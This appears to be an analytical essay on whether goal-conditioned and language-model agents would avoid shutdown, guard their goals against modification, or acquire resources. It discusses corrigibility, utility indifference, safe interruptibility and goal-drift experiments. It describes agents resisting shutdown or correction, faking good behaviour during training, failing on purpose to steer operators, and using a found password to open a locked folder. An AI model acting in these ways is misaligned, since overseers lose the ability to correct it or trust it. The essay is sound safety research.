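When both the command and the state are new, the definition allows any objective, and there is no familiar behaviour nearby for comparison. The only evidence is how the network has generalised elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, approach this kind of problem differently. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it.

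With many commands, the chance that the robot avoids shutdown for all of them also depends on whether their objectives are drawn independently. Suppose each of ten new commands has a 90% chance of making the robot avoid shutdown. If the draws are independent, the robot has only about a 35% chance of avoiding shutdown for all ten, and testing one command gives no evidence about the others. If one quirk of the goal encoder determines all ten outcomes, the chance is 90%, and testing one command is enough to predict the rest. Real networks are probably somewhere in between, so a tester should try several new commands.

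### Wider training leaves fewer goals to swap

An agent with many goals visits more states in training, so fewer remain whose rewards we can permute freely. For example, a robot that practises reaching only the ten cells in the first room may never see what is behind the door, while one that practises reaching all 40 cells has to go through it.

Experiments with CoinRun support the general idea. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly, and found that agents misgeneralised less often as that share rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it could then find coins anywhere in the level. Going to the far end is no longer optimal once some coins are elsewhere, so training rules it out. But a rule such as "collect coins in the rightmost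 fifth, otherwise go to the end" was still compatible with the training, and the agent didn't learn it. Its success therefore depended on how the network generalises as well as on which goals training ruled out.

In the nine-room example, suppose the agent visited six of the rooms in training. Only the other three are available for swaps, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 75%.

Wider training makes us more certain about what the agent is pursuing, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to shut down, because its goal may require it to stay on. If its command names one of the six familiar rooms, and it has learned that command properly, it has an ordinary reason to stay on until it gets there. For a fully trained robot in the locked room, we no longer need to consider which goals are compatible with its training. We can go back to counting commands, nearly all of which require it to stay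 on.

### Whether training produces a goal

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal. Turner has since criticized how people use reward functions to describe trained agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that we shouldn't expect reward optimizers from the common training methods that adjust a policy directly according to its rewards.

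Krakovna and Kramar's theorem requires the agent's behaviour in new states to be optimal for some reward function, though the agent need not value its training reward. Turner thinks this requirement is also unrealistic. In an online discussion of the theorem, he pointed to a mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the top right corner. Most reward functions that fit its training give no particular reward for reaching that corner in a new maze, so drawing one uniformly at random would make this result very unlikely. The simpler guess that the mouse would pursue whatever had usually accompanied reward predicts the result much better.

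Krakovna replied that the compatible set is meant to predict only tendencies that most of its members share, such as avoiding shutdown, and not every aspect of how a network generalises. This position is consistent, but if uniform draws are so bad at predicting where a mouse goes, we need a separate reason to trust their predictions about shutdown.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that trained networks have a goal in any deeper sense than a pattern in their behaviour. They criticise the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents we could change while the rest of the system smoothly pursued the new goal. Keeping such a system flexible takes extra resources, they argue, because it has to retain information that is useful only for goals it doesn't currently have.

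Goal-conditioned agents may not be an exception, because their goal input contains the command, which isn't necessarily what the policy pursues. This is true even though designers deliberately do extra training so that the agent can use that input. Relabelling, for example, trains an agent to reach places nobody asked it to reach. A robot that is given the command "lab" and follows the blue line on the floor may have no objective beyond following blue lines. In a building without blue lines, whether it shuts down depends on its other habits, which we can't learn by counting reward functions.

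### How likely each compatible goal is

Even if the agent does learn a reward function, the share n/(n + 1) is a probability only if training is equally likely to pick each compatible one. Thorstad disputes this assumption with the example of an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, and you have presumably never been in this situation. The number of bad options doesn't make you much less likely to walk away, because you have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

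Belrose and Pope make the same point with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has hundreds of millions of digits. Nearly all of these functions are useless on other sums. If training picked one uniformly at random, the network would almost certainly fail on those sums too, but in fact it generalised.

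They also report that bad solutions are not hard to find. When researchers rewarded networks for poor performance on held-out data, the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new data. Many of them were close in weight space to the networks that ordinary training finds. Something other than the number of available solutions must therefore steer ordinary training away from the bad ones.

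Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions may have far more settings than complicated ones. A random draw of settings could therefore favour networks that generalise.

One version of this idea is the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) introduces a way to estimate how much of the space of possible weights behaves like a given trained network. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as consistent with the hypothesis. On their account, networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more of this space and training is sensitive to that.

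The evidence for the volume hypothesis is mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that when researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data, the network generalised poorly, whereas another method of estimating volumes supported the hypothesis. These experiments used training sets of different sizes. Pakman and colleagues tried sizes in between and found that gradient-based training generally had less of an advantage over random sampling as the training set grew. With enough data, a random draw over weights may therefore be a decent approximation of gradient-based training. But the shutdown theorem requires a uniform draw over reward functions, which is very different from a random draw over weights.

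The result of a uniform draw also depends on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. Similarly, the guarantee in the nine-room example is 90% if we describe the rooms as nine separate states, but 50% if the agent's objective treats them all as a single kind of place, because there is then in effect only one alternative to shutdown.

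In a discussion below the post, its author says that most possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, but evolution produces plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less when the count is less like how training works. This seems the right standard for judging the shutdown theorem, whose count is very different from anything that happens inside a network.

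However, the theorem's conclusion can hold even if the draw isn't exactly uniform, because the earlier result for commands with unequal frequencies also applies to goals with unequal chances of being learned. With nine rooms, avoiding shutdown is still the more likely outcome if each swapped goal is more than a ninth as likely as the original. The critics therefore need a reason to expect training to strongly favour shutdown goals over their swapped versions. The best reason would be that the agent practised shutting down.

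### Reaching the new states from the old ones

Theorem 2 in Krakovna and Kramar's paper assumes that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. This implies a drastic change of surroundings, and they list the assumption among those they would like to see relaxed.

The swap also needs a restriction in the other direction. Suppose a robot trains at a dock one step from a lab, and always goes to the lab, where it receives 1 per step. A one-way staircase, which it never uses, leads from the dock to a landing. From the landing, it can enter a shutdown state or an attic where it can stay. Suppose the goal also gives a single reward of 5 for shutdown and nothing for the attic. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the dock is 9 for going to the lab and 4.05 for climbing the stairs and shutting down. Going to the lab is optimal, so this goal is compatible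 with training.

If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the attic, climbing to the attic returns 40.5. A robot with the swapped goal would have used the stairs in training, and this one didn't. The swap therefore makes a compatible goal incompatible, even though it changes only the rewards of states the robot never visited. Compatibility depends on those rewards too, because it requires the robot's actions to have been better than the ones it passed up.

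This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, where nothing the character does can move the coin to a different part of the level, or when somebody carries a robot to a new building. It does arise when the robot could have entered the new area during training, and its decision not to go there is then evidence about its goals.

### A shutdown that lasts, and a penalty that stops

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent can receive a room's reward repeatedly but the terminal state's reward only once. This asymmetry accounts for much of the theorem's strength. Turner and colleagues' average-reward result, by contrast, treats shutdown as a state where the agent stays forever, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

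If shutdown gives its reward at every later step, it is equivalent to a room one step away. The swap is then guaranteed to work only with other rooms one step away, because a more distant room, d steps away, returns only γᵈ⁻¹ times as much as shutdown for the same reward. If the two rewards are close, the agent shuts down both before and after a swap with the more distant room.

Suppose one of the ten endings has a reward of 1 per step, another has 0.95 and the rest have 0. There are 90 such goals. With a discount factor of 0.9, 73 favour staying on and 17 favour shutdown. If shutdown gave its reward only once, all 90 would favour staying on. Above a discount factor of about 0.994, the distances no longer affect the result for these goals, and the count is 81 to 9, the nine-to-one ratio again. The closer two rewards are, the higher the discount factor must be. If they are equal, no discount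 factor below 1 is high enough for the swap to work on a more distant room.

So a permanent shutdown weakens the guarantee, but the tendency is still there. Negative rewards can reverse it. Take the common reward of −1 per step until the goal and 0 afterwards, and suppose that shutdown costs a single −1 and then ends the run. An agent d steps from its goal passes through d − 1 other states on the way, so its return is

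−(γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹)

while shutting down returns −γ. If the goal is one step away, the agent goes there at no cost. If it is two steps away, the two options tie. If it is three or more steps away, shutting down is strictly better for any discount factor above 0. For a goal nine steps away and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent compares a return of about −5.1 for finishing its task with −0.9 for giving up.

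The table counts commands for the nine rooms plus "Off", with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward for each command | Shutdown gives its reward once | Shutdown gives its reward at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the named place, 0 elsewhere | 9 favour staying on, 1 favours shutdown | 9 favour staying on, 1 favours shutdown |
| 0 at the named place, −1 elsewhere | 1 favours staying on, 1 is a tie, 8 favour shutdown | 9 favour staying on, 1 favours shutdown |

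Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which behavior is best in a run that never ends. But if shutdown ends the run, the penalties end too, so the subtraction makes shutting down more attractive. Designers who want the agent to finish its task can penalize it for every step it skips by shutting down, but this would restore the incentive to stay on.

CoinRun is a poor example of the shutdown theorem because a level ends when the character gets the coin. The coin therefore gives its reward only once, as shutdown does in Krakovna and Kramar's setting. The coin's V can't be above 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that swapping the coin's reward with shutdown's will change the agent's choice.

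### When "shut down" is a command

The designers of a goal-conditioned agent can include shutdown among the goals it practises, though the discussion so far has assumed that they don't. Thorstad draws an analogy with his dog, who on walks would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. He objects that arguments about shutdown usually describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. A goal-conditioned policy takes the request as an input, so the same robot can prefer to stay on when its command is "lab" and to switch off when its command is "Off".

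Once training includes the "Off" command, the shutdown state is no longer new. Under that command, Krakovna and Kramar's swap would move the high reward from Off to some unfamiliar room. The robot would have had no reason to switch off in training when told to, so the swapped goal isn't compatible with training, and their proof doesn't apply to this command.

That doesn't prove that the robot will obey "Off" somewhere new. Training shows only that, under this command, Off is better than the alternatives the robot had at the time. Suppose Off has a reward of 1, and the nine unfamiliar rooms have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. If Off gives its reward at every step, the robot is certain to switch off. If Off gives its reward only once, the robot switches off only when all nine rooms have very low rewards. The probability of that is less than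 one in 20 million. Both calculations are consistent with the same obedient behaviour in training, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

A better approach is to practise the command in many places, including partway through other tasks and where the robot has something else to do. Each new place rules out some of the objectives under which the robot would ignore "Off". Testers can then hold back some places, as they can hold back some cells, and measure how often the robot switches off there. Thorstad accepts a practical suggestion to this effect from the literature on shutdown, that training should include plenty of experience with shutdown requests. Accidental practice through relabelling may also help, although a robot that always switched off at its dock may have learned little about switching off in a corridor.

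Training on "Off" does not change what the other commands require. A robot told to go to cell 25 still has to stay on to get there, and it may have a reason to keep the operator from replacing that command with "Off". This is a problem about changing an agent's goal partway through a task.

Another approach is to remove the preference for staying on under every command. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small gridworlds to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still collecting as many coins as possible given the length of the run. If an agent has no such preference, a high reward in a distant room gives it no reason to avoid an early shutdown. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

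Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps are worth a thousand coins. An "Off" command reduces usefulness much less, because the robot gives up its task only when somebody tells it to. But this protects people only if they can give the command and the robot has learned to obey it where they need it.

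## When the goal changes during a task

Suppose a robot is on its way to cell 25 when the operator says "cell 4". A goal-conditioned policy acts on whatever goal is in its input, so a competent robot heads for cell 4 instead. Its behavior before the new command arrives is harder to predict. If it can foresee the change and influence it, the old worry that an agent has a reason to keep its present goal (goal-content integrity) applies.

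### The argument for keeping a goal

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent judges its options by how well they serve its present goal, both now and later.
2. Its later actions will serve whatever goal it has at the time.
3. Actions that serve a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
4. The agent can prevent the change, at a cost smaller than the loss the change would cause.

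So the agent has a reason to prevent the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that an agent is more likely to achieve its end goal if future versions of it pursue the same goal, and *Institutional AI* (2026) gives essentially the same reason. The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, which is why Bostrom could list goal-content integrity among the convergent means. Gallow doubts much of that list but still finds that agents with random desires are biased towards preserving them.

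Any of the premises can fail. A robot bolted to the floor out of the operator's earshot can't prevent anything, so premise 4 is false for it. Premise 3 fails if both goals call for the same actions. In a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing wouldn't produce more paperclips, an agent that dropped the second half of this goal would still make the same number of paperclips and kill nobody.

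An agent can protect its goal by behaving as its trainers want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans over a long horizon and does this throughout training, because misbehaving would lead the trainers to modify it. After training, it pursues the goal it had all along. A tester who sees no resistance therefore can't conclude that the agent is indifferent to having its goal changed.

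### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Premise 1 has received the most direct attack. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time the agent stops taking the means to the goal, it no longer has that goal.

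In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and his co-authors, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, and she stops painting. According to Southan and his co-authors, she is not irrational at any time.

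The critic replies that there is such a time, namely when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall blue at that moment, and she knows it won't be blue unless she keeps the goal. The paper anticipates this reply, which it calls the delay objection, and answers that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they won't have when the failure occurs. The critic still thinks it is irrational not to take a necessary means, whether or not anyone later counts the result as a failure.

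Philosophers have a related dispute about what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. On a "wide-scope" reading, it requires only that a person not hold an end while refusing the means, so dropping the end also satisfies it. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* records the objection that this reading treats taking the means and dropping the end too much alike. On this reading, Marian could satisfy reason equally well by painting or by losing interest, which may seem odd.

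I don't think anyone building a goal-conditioned agent has to settle this dispute.

Southan says in the forum discussion that preserving a goal is usually rational. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, and he says it doesn't predict what an agent will do. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, but he points out that this depends on assumptions about how people build them, and the convergence thesis was meant to hold without such assumptions.

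For a trained agent, those assumptions are in the formula that training maximises. Another example from the discussion shows how. On Monday night, Ronya drops her goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A critic counts one failure, because he applies Monday's goal to Tuesday. Southan counts none, because by Tuesday it isn't her goal. If g₀ is the goal the agent has now and gₜ is the goal it has t steps later, the two ways of counting correspond to two returns:

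- by the original command: E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, g₀)]
- by the current command: E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, gₜ)]

R(s, g) is the reward for state s under goal g. Premise 1 holds for an agent that maximises the original-command return and fails for one that maximises the current-command return.

### Three ways to train for a change

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step under its current command, starting now, with a discount factor of 0.95. After each step, there is a 10% chance that the operator permanently replaces the command, and the robot's work on the new command earns no reward under the old one.

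An original-command agent values the future only by the command it has now. If it allows the change, its present goal is worth

1 + 0.95 × 0.9 + (0.95 × 0.9)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.855) ≈ 6.9

If the agent blocks the change, the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The agent would give up six steps of work to do so, even if the operator might still replace the command during those steps. Once a new command replaces the old one, the agent protects the new one just as strongly.

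A current-command agent trains on episodes in which the goal changes partway through, and it earns reward for whichever command is in force. If the new command also earns 1 per step, its return is 20 whether or not the change happens, so it has no reason to interfere. This removes the motive to guard a goal simply because it is the present one. But the agent now has a reason to care how easy each goal is:

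| Agent | Reward per step under the new command | Return if it allows the change | Return if it blocks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-command | Any | 6.9 | 20 |
| Current-command | 0.5 | 13.4 | 20 |
| Current-command | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Current-command | 2 | 33.1 | 20 |

If the present command earns x per step and the new one earns y, blocking the change gains the original-command agent 13.1x and the current-command agent 13.1(x − y). The current-command agent therefore resists a change to a harder goal and welcomes a change to an easier one. It also has a reason to bring about an easier goal sooner if it can. In the forum discussion, the critic who wrote down undiscounted versions of the two returns likewise said that maximising by the current goal produces an agent that would like to give itself very easy goals.

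A robot can influence its goal without access to its own code. If operators tend to give up on "cell 25" after a few failures and ask for "cell 4" instead, the robot can get more reward by failing on purpose. Designers can prevent it from learning this by drawing the new goals at random during training, so that nothing it does affects them. But this training doesn't determine what the robot will do when an operator's next command does depend on its behaviour.

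In the standard method, each episode has one goal that the agent cannot change, so training neither rewards nor punishes attempts to block a change. The agent may well switch smoothly when its goal input changes, because it was trained to pursue every goal from many states, but it has never had to choose whether to allow a change.

The way training episodes are recorded can undo this neutrality. If operators change commands during training and an engineer stores each change as the end of one episode and the start of another, every stored episode still has one goal, but the reward for the old command stops at the change. A learner that counts the rewards it actually collected will therefore value the command at 6.9 with changes and 20 without them. If the learner can do anything to prevent changes, the engineer has accidentally built an original-command agent.

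### Getting an agent to accept modification

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent has an incentive by default to resist them. In Thorstad's list of the paper's conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

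One proposal they analyse, utility indifference, pays the agent for what it loses. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that moves an AI from one utility function, U_X, to another, U_Y. The AI should want to keep the switch working, and should want neither to prevent anyone from pressing it nor to cause them to press it. In the version that a second article, also called *Utility indifference*, sets out, the agent receives U_Y plus a compensation θ after the switch:

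θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

In the example where the new command earns only 0.5 per step, it is worth 10 from the moment of the change, while the old command would have been worth 20. The compensation θ is therefore 10, and with it, allowing the change returns 20, the same as blocking it. If the new command earned 2 per step, θ would be −20, removing the agent's incentive to cause the change.

The second article reports that people now consider this version flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The new goal appears in θ with a minus sign, so the agent may benefit from making that goal look unattainable. Indifference also leaves some of the conditions for corrigibility unmet. For example, if the microphone that receives new commands breaks, an indifferent robot loses nothing by leaving it broken. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no proposal had been shown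 to satisfy all the conditions, and that the problem was wide open.

A 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates, shows why even a small preference can lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed reliably prevents pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference reliably causes it. If the button changes the agent's goal instead of shutting it down, this result matches the table above, where the agent has no motive to interfere only if it values the two expected outcomes exactly equally.

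The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Designers could break that assumption by penalizing tampering. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 13.1 to deter the original-command agent, and grow with the value of the task. It would also have to cover every way of influencing an operator, including ways the designers haven't thought of.

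Orseau and Armstrong addressed the problem through the learning algorithm. They worried that a robot that loses reward whenever someone presses a red button may learn to disable the button. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), they formally defined safe interruptibility and proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property, while a similar algorithm called Sarsa needs only an easy modification.

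Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the value of an action differently. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa instead adds the discounted value of the action the agent took next, even if an operator forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. When a goal-conditioned Q-learner updates its estimate for "cell 25", it calculates future value as if the goal will remain cell 25. It values the command at 20 even if operators often change it, so it estimates no advantage from blocking them.

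This protection applies only when an interruption is treated as an override of the agent's actions. If the interruption instead looks like part of the environment, such as a door that closes when the operator speaks, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it like any other obstacle. Safe interruptibility doesn't require ignorance, though, since Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to make an ideal agent safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

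### Commands that arrive late

In the locked room, a competent robot takes the key for 30 of the 40 commands if it hears the command first. Now suppose it passes the hook before the operator names a cell and can't come back for the key. It has to make the same choice in every episode, so it compares the average return from taking the key with the average return from leaving it.

Suppose that reaching the named cell earns 1 once, fetching the key takes four extra steps, and the cells are otherwise equally far away. With a discount factor of 0.95, taking the key multiplies the reward for success by 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, but guarantees success. Leaving the key preserves the full reward but succeeds only a quarter of the time. Since 0.81 is more than 0.25, the robot takes the key in every episode, including the quarter in which the key turns out to be unnecessary. It would still take the key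 if the detour were 27 steps.

POWER is a good guide to an agent's choices in this position, provided that its average weights each goal by how often operators actually give it.

Those frequencies now determine whether the robot always or never takes the key. If 90% of commands name cells in the first room, leaving the key returns 0.90 and taking it returns 0.81, so the robot never takes it. Once more than about 18.5% of commands name cells behind the door, it takes the key in every episode. A gradual shift in what operators ask for can therefore move the robot from never taking the key to always taking it when the command comes late, whereas the same shift only gradually changes how often it takes the key when it hears the command first.

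A current-command agent is always partly in this position, because another command may follow the one it has. Suppose a robot is standing in cell 4, earning a reward of 1 per step, with the usual 10% chance after each step that its command changes. The command changes only once, to one of the 40 cells picked at random. The cupboard with the key is about to close for good, and fetching the key means four steps without reward. Ignoring travel time to the next cell, staying put is worth 6.9 + 0.25 × 13.1, or about 10.2. Fetching the key first is worth 0.81 × 20, or about 16.3, so the robot should fetch it even though its present command doesn't require it.

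An original-command agent in the same place would leave the key, which doesn't help it reach cell 4, and would try to block the change instead. So training an agent to accept new goals can remove the convergent motive to block goal changes while strengthening the one to acquire resources such as the key. If the cupboard stays open, the trade-off mostly disappears, since the robot can wait to see whether it needs the key.

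### What earlier commands leave behind

If the robot took the key because of the command "cell 25", it still has the key when the operator changes the command to "cell 4". Anyone who sees the robot then may wrongly conclude that it wants keys for their own sake.

Suppose each goal leads the robot to acquire some resource with probability 0.2, and it never gives the resource up. The chance that it has the resource after ten goals is

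1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

This figure holds only if the goals are independent draws. If one customer repeats the same request ten times, the chance stays at 0.2. The probability of acquisition also has to stay the same, although a robot with some resources may find it easier to get more, and people who notice what it is doing may make it harder. Finally, the resource must not wear out, run out or be taken back.

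The assumption that the robot gives nothing up matters most. If a robot that holds the resource returns it with probability 0.2 during each later goal, the chance that it has the resource after ten goals falls to about 0.50. If the return probability is 0.8, the chance is 0.2 after the first goal and stays there. If the robot can acquire five such resources independently and never returns them, it has about a 57% chance of holding all five after ten goals, although the chance that any one goal leads it to collect all five is only about 0.03%.

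Ordinary commands give the robot little reason to return anything. Going back to the hook takes extra steps and earns no reward under the command "cell 4", and a current-command agent may need the key again. Training can hide this problem because trainers usually reset the environment after each episode. The reset puts the key back on its hook, so the robot never faces the consequences of keeping it. In a real building, someone has to put the key back, or designers have to make returning it part of every task.

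### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents can also drift from a goal that no operator has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated stock-trading job. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and arranged the stocks so that it couldn't do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that encouraged the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

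Their main score, drift, is the drop in the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal when this pressure is added. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. They tested four models with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

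Another version tested whether the model would come to treat a means as an end. The model first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. It drifted more from its main goal when the temporary phase was longer. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the models increasingly continued the patterns in their context as it grew longer. This mechanism differs from instrumental convergence, but it could also leave an agent pursuing resources after they had served their purpose.

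Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and ten seeds. Unlike the older GPT-4o-mini, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within the next ten steps.

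In some of the runs with a temporary goal, the models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the ones they had bought earlier or inherited, even though the prompt explicitly told them to use their whole budget. They had identified the new goal, but the portfolio still reflected the old one. This is a mild case of resources acquired under one command remaining in place after the command changes.

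In the experiment closest to giving a new command mid-task, Menon and colleagues reversed the model's goal. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) to ask for low emissions, then ran it for ten more steps. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually succeeded.

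The experiment can't show that the failures are goal-guarding, though they might look like it. Nobody told the models that a change was coming, and they had no way to prevent it. Menon and colleagues allow that the models may have missed the edit, or noticed it and chosen to continue as before. A long record of profitable trades could lead a model to keep buying profitable stocks even if it doesn't value keeping its goal.

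Drift in the other direction is clear evidence that a model doesn't follow its goal reliably. It is much weaker evidence against the goal-content integrity argument, which concerns agents that judge the future by their present goal and can foresee a change to it. A model that gradually adopts the goal in its emails doesn't fit that description, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The drift does count against the assumption that these particular models already guard their goals well. An absence of drift isn't purely good news either, because agents that resist drift may also resist correction, as Menon and colleagues point out.

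A tester looking for goal-guarding would have to use a simulation, announce the goal change in advance, and let the agent block it by giving something up. The tester could then vary how much the agent must give up and how hard the new goal is. An original-command agent would give something up to keep its goal however easy the new one was, whereas a current-command agent would do so only to avoid a harder goal. An agent that merely continues the pattern in its context might fail to switch goals after the change, but it would have no reason to give anything up beforehand.

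## Language-model agents that follow instructions

The trading models in the drift experiments received their goal as a sentence in a prompt. Similar agents now write software, browse the web and carry out long workflows, and a user can give the same weights a new job every hour. They resemble the delivery robot but accept a much wider range of instructions. "Most goals" in the theorems can be read as "most instructions" only if an instruction does the same job as the parameter θ.

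### The instruction as a parameter

The numbers that Theorem 3.6 compares are easy to get from a language model, because from a fixed starting state each instruction gives the agent some probability of ending in A and some of ending in B.

Suppose an agent works on an office computer that holds 40 reports. Ten are in an open folder, and the other 30 are in a folder locked with a colleague's password, which the agent can find in a stray note. Each instruction asks for a summary of one report by number, such as "Summarise report 25". An agent that does whatever the summary requires will use the password for 30 of the 40 instructions, just as the locked-room robot takes the key for 30 of its 40 cells.

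A robot receives its goal through a separate input, whereas a language model reads one long text. That text contains the user's request, the developer's system prompt, the files the agent has opened and any messages it has received, and each part can change what the agent does. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an instruction in the system prompt, however firmly worded, is "only another consideration the model weighs".

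So the user's sentence doesn't fix the agent's utilities the way a goal fixes a robot's reward. We can still treat the sentence as θ if we hold everything else constant, but the count then applies only to that system prompt and set of files. If the developer adds "Never use another person's password", the count may fall from 30 to 0. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. These refusals are part of the policy, so they remain when an ordinary user swaps one report number for another.

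### Rejecting a means

Theorem A.13 covers only rules that choose by expected utility. Suppose a model will not use a colleague's password without permission, and report 25 can't be opened without that password. If the instruction names report 4, the model always summarises it. If reports 4 and 25 are swapped along with their utilities, any rule that A.13 covers would always summarise report 25, but this model stops and explains that it has no access. Both goals give one summary a utility of 1 and everything else 0, so the difference must come from how the model would have to get the report, and A.13 doesn't apply.

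Making the route part of the outcome might let the model count as a maximiser, but users still couldn't give it every goal that the theorem's permutations produce. The model would have a low utility for "report 25, summarised with a borrowed password", and some permutations would move that low utility to "report 4, summarised in the ordinary way". No user can give the model this goal by picking a number from 1 to 40, because its aversion to borrowed passwords comes from training and stays the same when the instruction changes, like the standing reward for leaving the key on its hook.

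Theorem 3.6 can still apply, because it does not restrict how the agent arrives at its probabilities. Let B contain the endings in which the agent has opened the locked folder, and A all the others. If the model uses the password in 60% of the runs that need it, then 30 instructions favour B and 10 favour A, so the retargeting factor is 3. If it uses the password in 20% of those runs, no instruction favours B, and the theorem predicts no tendency to open the folder. An aversion to certain means can therefore weaken or remove the tendency, depending on how often the model uses those means anyway.

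### Matched instructions

Sentences have no natural permutations, but a tester can write instructions that differ only in the outcome they name. "Summarise report 4" and "Summarise report 25" have the same length, tone and difficulty. If the model uses the password for one and not the other, the wording is unlikely to be the reason. The tester should also move reports between the folders from run to run, so that the contents of report 25 can't explain the difference.

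This is the goal-swap test from earlier, with a permission condition added for language models. The table shows how many instructions would lead each of three kinds of model to use the password.

| Model | 30 locked reports, password forbidden | 30 locked reports, password allowed | 10 open reports, password allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever the summary requires | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects forbidden means | 0 | 30 | 0 |
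| Uses passwords out of habit | 30 | 30 | 10 |

If a model never uses the password when the rules forbid it, it may be choosing not to, or it may have failed to find the note. Running the test with the password allowed distinguishes these explanations, because a model that can't find the note won't use the password either way.

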